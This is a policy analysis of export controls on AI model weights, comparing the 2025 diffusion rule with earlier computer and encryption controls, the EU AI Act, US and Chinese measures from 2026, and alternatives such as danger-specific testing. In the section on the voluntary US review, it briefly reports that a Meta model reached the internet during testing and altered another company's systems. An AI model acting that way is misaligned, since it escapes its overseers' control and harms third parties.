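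Anthropic, by contrast, strongly supported the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" but did not discuss open weights. Most of the comment was about chips. Anthropic argued that only a worldwide licence requirement can stop smugglers, because they use shell companies in third countries. As a closed developer, Anthropic had less to fear from a weight control than a company that gives customers copies of its models. MIRI also supported the rule and used its comment to discuss a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development.

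Open-source organisations do not appear to have publicly welcomed the exemption. It gave them little they didn't already have, since the export regulations already excluded published technology.

### An exemption "for now"

BIS said that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now", which a developer could reasonably have taken as a warning. A large model takes many months to plan and train, so a company that started in January 2025 could not be sure it would still be free to publish the weights when it finished.

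Suppose a company would spend $500 million on an open model. It expects to earn $600 million from hosting and related services if it can publish the weights, but only $300 million if BIS requires a licence by then. If p is the probability of a new control, the project breaks even when:

600 × (1 − p) + 300 × p = 500

This gives p = 1/3. If the company thinks a control is more than 1/3 likely, it should not train the model as an open model, even though no control exists yet.

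The best reply is that BIS could not have offered much more certainty, because an agency can amend its own regulations. An exemption without the words "for now" would have been almost as easy to withdraw. BIS could still have reduced the uncertainty by promising a notice period or exempting any model whose training began before a new control.

Think tanks have since proposed stronger protection for open models in general. The conservative Manhattan Institute called for a "safe harbor" for open weights in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A safe harbor protects developers from legal penalties if they meet stated conditions, so they can rely on it more than on an official's current view of the risks.

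A related argument about weight controls in general is that the first control makes the next one easier. When BIS wrote 4E091, it did most of the drafting that a control on open models would need. Open-source groups had reason to watch BIS closely. Less than three months before the rule, Mozilla (2024) had responded to BIS's proposed reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI models by asking it to keep open source in mind.

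But later events give this argument little support. The Commerce Department did not use 4E091 when it controlled Anthropic's models in June 2026, and BIS repealed the entry that November. A control on open weights would also have faced the free-speech objection.

### Small firms that fine-tune

Kanan warned that the rule could stifle innovation at small companies and among academic researchers. The worry is that a small company that fine-tunes open models and keeps the results private would have to count training operations and hire export lawyers.

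The derived-model allowance removes most of this concern. If a company rents chips for $2 an hour each, using up even the minimum allowance costs about $35 million. A start-up that has spent $1 million can tell from its bills that it is far below the limit.

The worry is more reasonable for a start-up that trains on a closed chatbot's answers, because Technical Note 3 is ambiguous. BIS could have spared these companies by exempting anyone whose own spending on computation was below a fixed amount.

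### Research that needs the weights

The case against restricting open weights is strongest for research. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examines what researchers do with open models that they cannot do with closed ones. All three work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

They chose eight families of open models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and looked for papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned them in the title or abstract. For each family they took up to 100 of the most cited papers and checked whether the work required the weights. They reviewed about 550 papers and found 258 that did. For comparison, they examined 137 papers that used closed models.

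| What researchers do with a model | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|
| Continue its pre-training on new data | Yes |
| Compress it to run more cheaply | Yes |
| Combine it with other models | Yes |
| Measure how it runs on particular hardware | Yes |
| Modify it in other ways | Yes |
| Fine-tune it | Mostly |
| Examine its internal workings | Mostly |
| Give it prompts and study its answers | No |

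Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model or see a little of its internal workings, but this access is usually too limited for research. In the papers on closed models, researchers did little except send prompts. Miller and colleagues also pointed out that developers can retire old versions of a closed model, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them.

This is good evidence that published weights make certain kinds of research possible. It does not measure how much AI research depends on them, because the sample came from a search for papers about well-known open models. It also does not show how valuable the research was, or whether closed developers could support more of it by giving researchers better access.

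The 2025 rule would not have interfered with this work, because BIS exempted published weights. Most of the models in the study were also far too small for 4E091, with between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. By BIS's formula, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Even a control on open models at the same threshold would not have affected this work. The risk to these researchers would have come from a much lower threshold, or from losing access to larger open models in the future.

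### Chips for open developers

Limits on chips could also hold back people who train open models, even though BIS exempted their weights from controls. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which used it to argue for keeping the limits. Its comment quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's main constraint. Liang estimated that Chinese companies needed up to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same results. These were effects of earlier controls on China, but a cap on other countries could have had similar effects.

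For most countries, the cap would probably have left enough chips to train at least one strong open model. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a typical country's 50,000 chips could supply the middle estimate of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training compute in about 22 days. But the developer would have had to share those chips with any banks, hospitals and ministries that also wanted them.

Small orders faced even fewer restrictions. As Anthropic complained, a buyer in one of these countries could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips without a review, and the order did not count against the cap. That many chips could perform the 5.8 × 10^24 operations used to train Kimi K2.5 in about 14 weeks. A well-funded start-up could therefore have trained a leading open model of early 2026 with an order worth about $40 million. The limits would have hindered developers more if they needed many experimental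 runs before the final one or wanted to serve millions of users.

### Did restrictions hand the market to China?

In the July 2026 industry letter, the signatories warned that premature restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas", ComplexDiscovery reported. They were writing about controls in general, but Harithas of CSIS had made the same argument about the diffusion rule in 2025, contrasting an American "walled garden" with China's role as the patron of open-source development.

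Chinese open language models did overtake American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 leading models. Chinese developers also had more downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They accounted for 17.1 percent of all downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers, according to The Decoder. *China wins the open model race*, also from The Decoder, reported a count limited to popular new models that put China at 44 percent and the United States at 28 percent in 2025.

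By August 2026 the gap between individual companies was larger. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cited Hugging Face figures of 3 billion downloads for Qwen over the previous six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Qwen had more than four times as many downloads as the other two combined.

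Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one company may download a model thousands of times automatically while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for only 1 percent, according to Tencent Technology's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). No plausible amount of training would bring a model with a billion weights to 10^26 operations.

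The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China investigated three American companies, and their November 2026 report gives more direct evidence of business use. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model.

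The committee chairs concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the top American open model came tenth in the latest ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. The chairs compared the trend to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace.

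Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the evidence of dependence is mixed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but IANS reported that DoorDash could stop most of its other uses of Chinese models almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Brookings noted that American AI companies still earn far more directly from their models than Chinese ones do, because they sell access to closed models.

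American companies left room for Chinese competitors mainly by keeping their best models closed for commercial reasons. The rule was never enforced and is a poor explanation for this. In *Two Loops* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described how a lead can grow. Low prices and open weights attract users, their use helps developers improve the models, and the better models attract more users.

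The argument is stronger against a future licence requirement for publishing weights, which would fall mainly on American developers. Foreign customers who want their own copy of a model would have fewer American models to choose from. The House chairs are far more worried about Chinese models than most open-source groups, but they also want more American open-weight models. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their recommendations include a national initiative to build open-weight models and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

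## How do other controls treat technology that is already freely available?

US export controls now mostly do not apply to technology that is already public. The diffusion rule went further, because a company that published its own model could also free its rivals' closed models from control. Earlier US limits on computers and encryption changed only when officials revised them. The European Union's AI Act keeps its strictest duties on powerful models even if their developers publish them. In 2026 the US government controlled two closed models by name and reportedly left open models out of its voluntary review.

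| System | What sets the line | Effect of publishing the technology | How the line moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, 2025 | 10^26 training operations, or the number needed to match the best open model if higher | Frees the published model and sometimes closed ones | Automatically, with the best open model |
| US computer controls | The machine's speed | None, because the control is on hardware | By government decision |
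| US encryption controls | At first key length, later the type of product and customer | Since 2000, frees most published source code | By new regulations |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Removes some duties, but not for models with systemic risk | By Commission decision |
| US directive, June 2026 | The names of two models | Would probably have ended the control | There is no general line |
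| Voluntary US review, 2026 | "State-of-the-art" cyber ability in closed models | Takes the model out of the review | Unclear |
| China's draft controls, October 2026 | A list of technologies | Frees what is already public | By revising the list |

### Computers that caught up with the limit

The United States used to require licences to export fast computers, partly because other governments could use them to design nuclear weapons and break codes. Officials rated each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measures speed, whereas BIS's later threshold for AI models was a total number of operations.

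In 1994 the Clinton administration raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The next year it announced a system that sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to the third tier, which included China, India and Russia, needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian buyers. Presidents Clinton and Bush then raised the civilian limit five times.

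| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit grew 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a new measure and set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops. It has since raised that limit too.

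The 1995 decision drew on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They asked which computers the government could still control in practice. A machine was hard to control if it was small, cheap and sold in large numbers through dealers, or if its owner could add processors without the manufacturer's help. They judged that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that the limit of what was uncontrollable would rise to about 7,000 MTOPS by 1997.

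Goodman and colleagues treated that level as a floor for any sensible limit. They also thought a limit was worth keeping only if important military uses required faster machines than that. They found that many US national security programs ran on computers of about 7,000 MTOPS, or of 10,000 and above, so a limit could still serve some purpose.

Note 2 to 4E091 applies only the first half of this test. BIS raised the threshold when a strong open model appeared, but it did not identify which dangerous uses required a model above it.

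In 1998 GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, found that the study had no empirical evidence or analysis to support its conclusion that the machines were uncontrollable. The government had also asked for an assessment of how countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes, but the study did not include one. Its principal author told GAO that the government's data were insufficient. The administration had raised the limits without doing its own assessment.

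GAO also found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market. The computers were widely available largely because Americans had sold so many of them, so past exports helped to justify more exports. Note 2 could have worked similarly, because an American company's open release would have loosened the controls on other American companies.

In December 2000, GAO called the whole system of controlling computers by speed ineffective. Buyers could link many slower, uncontrolled machines into a cluster as fast as a controlled one, so the speed of a single machine was no longer a good measure of a country's computing power. Efficient training weakened the AI threshold in a similar way. Kimi K2.5, for example, matched Grok 4 with far fewer operations.

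Raising the limit was also slow. Under a 1997 law, the president had to wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before changing the computer speed above which exporters had to notify the government of a sale. While one increase was pending in 1999, Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 desktop with footage of tanks, boasting that the government classed it as a weapon. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. Note 2 required no report or wait, but someone still had to estimate N, whereas exporters in the 1990s could look up the limit.

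### Encryption

Until 1996 the State Department controlled most encryption products as munitions. From 1992 the government quickly approved mass-market software with short, 40-bit keys, which an eavesdropper could find in at most about a trillion guesses. When the Commerce Department took over at the end of 1996, it allowed 56-bit keys, which take up to 65,536 times as many guesses, for companies that promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

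At first, publishing encryption software did not exempt it from export controls. Commerce did not control printed source code, but it controlled the same code in electronic form and treated posting it on the internet as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Programmers challenged this rule on free-speech grounds. The rule is also a precedent for controlling uploads, which BIS chose not to do with model weights.

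The Commerce Department relaxed its encryption controls in stages. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review. It also let people post source code publicly without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. In 2011 BIS stopped controlling published mass-market encryption programs, along with programs compiled from published source code. In 2021 it stopped requiring notice for published source code that uses standard encryption methods.

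The notice requirement suggests an option between a licence and a complete exemption. BIS could have asked anyone publishing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to send the agency the model's web address and the number of operations used to train it. Officials would then have known when an open model passed the base threshold, and nobody would have needed permission to publish.

The mass-market rule for encryption is a poorer precedent for open weights. It covers products that are generally available to the public and whose encryption users can't easily change. Anyone can change an open model by training it further. A closed chatbot is closer to a mass-market product because its users can't easily change it, although they never receive a copy.

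### Foreign availability

Exporters who think a US control only sends customers to foreign suppliers can challenge it under part 768 of the EAR. They can submit evidence that the item has "foreign availability", which means a country can actually get a comparable item from a non-US source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. If BIS assesses the evidence and agrees, it normally lifts the control or approves the licence, but the president can keep the control for national security reasons.

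In a November 1996 executive order, President Clinton determined that exporting encryption products could harm national security even if foreign companies sold comparable products. He also ruled out the ordinary foreign-availability procedure for them, because debating the facts in public could reveal classified information. Foreign availability was therefore a reason to consider lifting a control, but it did not require the president to lift one.

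Note 2 is based on similar reasoning but has no foreign-availability procedure. For example, a Chinese company might publish a strong model, and an American company might want to export a slightly weaker closed one. In a foreign-availability case, the American company would give BIS evidence that the two models are comparable, and BIS could refuse because the closed model is much better at designing toxins. Under Note 2, the exemption would depend on the closed model's training operations, and BIS could not refuse it for that reason.

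A foreign-availability claim also requires the competing product to come from a non-US source, whereas an American company's open model could raise the Note 2 threshold. Counting American models makes sense for weights, because an attacker can download an American open model as easily as a Chinese one.

### Where the comparison with weights fails

The supply of computers is limited by manufacturing, while a published weights file can be copied for everyone who wants it. If a foreign factory made 500 fast machines a year, a US control could still slow down a country that wanted 5,000. The case for relaxing controls on equivalent products is therefore stronger for weights than it was for computers, provided the products really are equivalent.

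Equivalence was easier to judge for computers than it is for AI models. Although MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) was a crude measure, two machines of similar speed could usually run similar calculations. Two AI models with the same average score can differ widely in their biology or hacking abilities. Published encryption methods are easier still to compare, because a method gives the same protection to any programmer who uses it correctly, foreign or American.

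The harms differ as well. Strong encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and it leaves governments able to read fewer messages. A capable model can help an attacker directly. In *Model Panic*, R Street compares the risks of open models with those of open-source cryptography and operating systems, and asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. This is a good question for policymakers, but in biology, a restriction that only makes a capability harder to use may still be worthwhile if it stops novices.

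### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the sale and supply of AI models within the EU market, not their export. It exempts developers who release the weights of a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. These developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

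The relief does not extend to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of BIS's base threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

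The estimates in the table of leading open models put Llama 3.1 405B well above the EU threshold and Kimi K3 probably above it. The diffusion rule would have exempted both. Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10^24 operations, is below the EU threshold despite its high scores, so the same EU obligations would apply to it only if the Commission designated it. A lower threshold catches more models but can still miss capable ones that were trained efficiently.

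Open releases do not raise the EU threshold or exempt anyone else's model. The Commission can change the threshold to account for better algorithms or more efficient hardware, so it could lower it when developers learn to do more with less computation. BIS ruled out lowering N in this way. The EU's approach keeps the threshold closer to what models can do, but a developer planning a model cannot be sure what the threshold will be when training ends.

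The EU also defines openness more strictly. A licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to make a separate agreement with Meta. Meta therefore gets no open-source relief for the model in the EU, even though the weights probably count as "published" under US export law.

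The European Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from the market, but like other regulators, it cannot recall copies of weights that have already been released. The duties to test a model and reduce its risks can therefore do the most good before release.

### A control on two named models

Commerce's directive of 12 June 2026 applied only to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public comment. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, but it covered all foreign nationals and did not explain which of those uses the models enabled.

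In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the capability was already available. It said it had reviewed a report that it believed lay behind the order, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. This objection would not have helped Anthropic under either of the older approaches. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so it could not have raised the Note 2 threshold, and it is American, so it would not have shown foreign availability.

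Harvard Law Review suggested that Anthropic had a "plausible out" in section 734.7, which defines "published". The argument looks weak because Anthropic had let customers use the models but had not published the weights. If it had, its case would have been much stronger, because an "is informed" letter relies on the EAR, which don't cover published material. The directive therefore had the same gap as 4E091, since the government could stop a company from serving a model to foreigners but probably couldn't stop people from downloading one that was already published.

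It is also uncertain whether Commerce could restrict remote use. Rozenshtein thought export law applied most clearly to the weights, but controlling only the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use.

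The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic would bring Fable 5 back gradually and that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for release to US organisations.

Naming individual models lets officials act on evidence about a particular danger, but a written rule is harder to use against a company the government dislikes. BIS could have combined the two by keeping a threshold for most models and publishing its criteria for naming others.

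### The voluntary US review

In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models before release, but did not publish it. Three people familiar with the policy said the framework would not apply to open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese report based on American coverage, developers would submit closed American models that showed "state-of-the-art" cyber ability on benchmarks. The companies and the White House might disagree about what that phrase means. Open models could come under review later if their capabilities jumped, so their exclusion may be provisional, as BIS's exemption was.

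A "state-of-the-art" test would move with the strongest models, whether open or closed. If the leading closed models improve, a model that used to lead may no longer need testing, even though it is as dangerous as before. By contrast, Note 2 exempted a closed model only after an open one had caught up.

The White House has not explained why it left out open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* offers two likely reasons. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a review of those safeguards would achieve little. The administration also wants American companies to publish more models and compete with Chinese ones.

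The first reason supports using a different test. An evaluator can remove a model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The second reason concerns industrial policy and is equally strong however dangerous a model is.

Tech Policy Press used Meta's Muse Spark to illustrate the problem. Because of a testing company's mistake, version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during security testing and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the reported framework, that decision would remove version 1.2 from the review, even though publishing the weights would make any fault harder to correct.

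### China's draft export controls

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft resembles the diffusion rule in both respects.

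The Chinese draft seems to treat new releases differently. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the ministry said exports of open-source AI technology could qualify for easier treatment, including automatic licensing. If open-source exports need even an automatic licence, a developer may have to deal with the government before it publishes a model containing a restricted technology. US law exempts the upload itself, so the Chinese draft may give officials a chance to stop a release that BIS could not have stopped.

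DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets as "top-ranked" models. A threshold based on rank would rise as the leading models improved, so a model could stop being controlled when better ones appeared. The ministry also said it would adjust the list as technology developed. Public comment closed on 15 November, so the final rules may differ.

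Officials had been considering tighter limits for some time. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, described a three-level approach in which developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. They also argued that Beijing's support for open weights exploits the lack of any American legal tool for regulating published weights.

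In July, China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). In October, the think tank's analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* called the draft a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models.

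Such a shift would have mattered for the diffusion rule because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. If Beijing stopped them from publishing their next generation, N would stop rising unless developers elsewhere published something better. A foreign government could therefore have loosened the US controls by encouraging publication or kept them tight by forbidding it.

### Testing for specific dangers

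An alternative is to test each powerful model for specific dangers before release. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei opposed a general ban on open weights and said tests should be used to determine whether a given open model adds risk.

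Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if tests held back open competitors. But the proposal would also cover Anthropic's own models, and it would stop developers from avoiding scrutiny by publishing their models. Amodei accepted that the tests would be effective only if they were global and China took part.

A limit on dangerous capabilities is harder to apply once someone has published a model that exceeds it. Suppose officials ban the release of any model that scores 70 or more on a reliable test of help with biological weapons. A foreign company then publishes one that scores 75, and an American company wants to publish one that scores 72. Blocking the American model would deprive attackers of very little, but allowing it would tie the limit to the best open model after all, though by its score in biology rather than its average across many subjects.

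One solution would be to borrow the procedure for foreign availability. The American company could ask for an exception, and officials could compare the two models in the relevant field, including how much each costs to run and how easily a novice can use it. They could refuse the exception if the new model added to the danger. This would be slower than Note 2, but a foreign release would not automatically remove the limit for everyone else.

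A fixed line is most useful against the first model to cross it, because at that point nobody can download a substitute.

### Releasing models in stages

In a staged release, a developer might first offer remote access, then give the weights to approved testers, and publish them only if the results are acceptable. Each step reveals problems while the developer can still stop. Özcan and colleagues favour tiered release, along with investment in technical safeguards and in society's preparedness.

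An export rule could allow limited sharing of model weights on easier terms than 4E091 did. For example, BIS could have created a licence exception for sending weights to qualified safety testers abroad, with security conditions and a deadline for deleting the copies.

A staged release achieves less if a rival publishes an equally capable model partway through. The developer may then reasonably finish the release early, but it should first check that the rival's model is just as capable in the dangerous fields. A short delay also helps little in biology, where Amodei expects defence against engineered viruses to take years even in the best case.

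### Controls at other points

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which leaves room to act both before and after a model is published. Before publication, the main inputs are chips and training data. Anthropic wants stricter limits on chips for China and action against companies that distil American models on a large scale. Neither measure requires judging whether a finished model is open, and both would also affect models that a government trains in secret.

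Chip controls apply whether the chips are used for a dangerous model or a translation program, and they become less effective as training becomes more efficient. Distillation is hard to police because a developer's questions to a chatbot can look much like a customer's, although a very large number of questions may reveal the distillation.

After a model is published, controls can still target the places where people download and run it. Tech Policy Press argued that a US ban on models that had failed a safety review could reach Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It acknowledged that companies and data centres outside US jurisdiction would be harder to reach, and proposed working with China to deal with them.

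This would work best for very large models. Most people would have to rent chips to run a model the size of Kimi K3, and a cloud company could refuse to host it. But people can run a small model on a laptop without a cloud company, and someone could compress a large model or distil it into a smaller one.

Even a late ban on hosting a model could make it more expensive to run. But the ban would also burden legitimate users, such as a hospital that had built a diagnostic program on the model and would need time to replace it.
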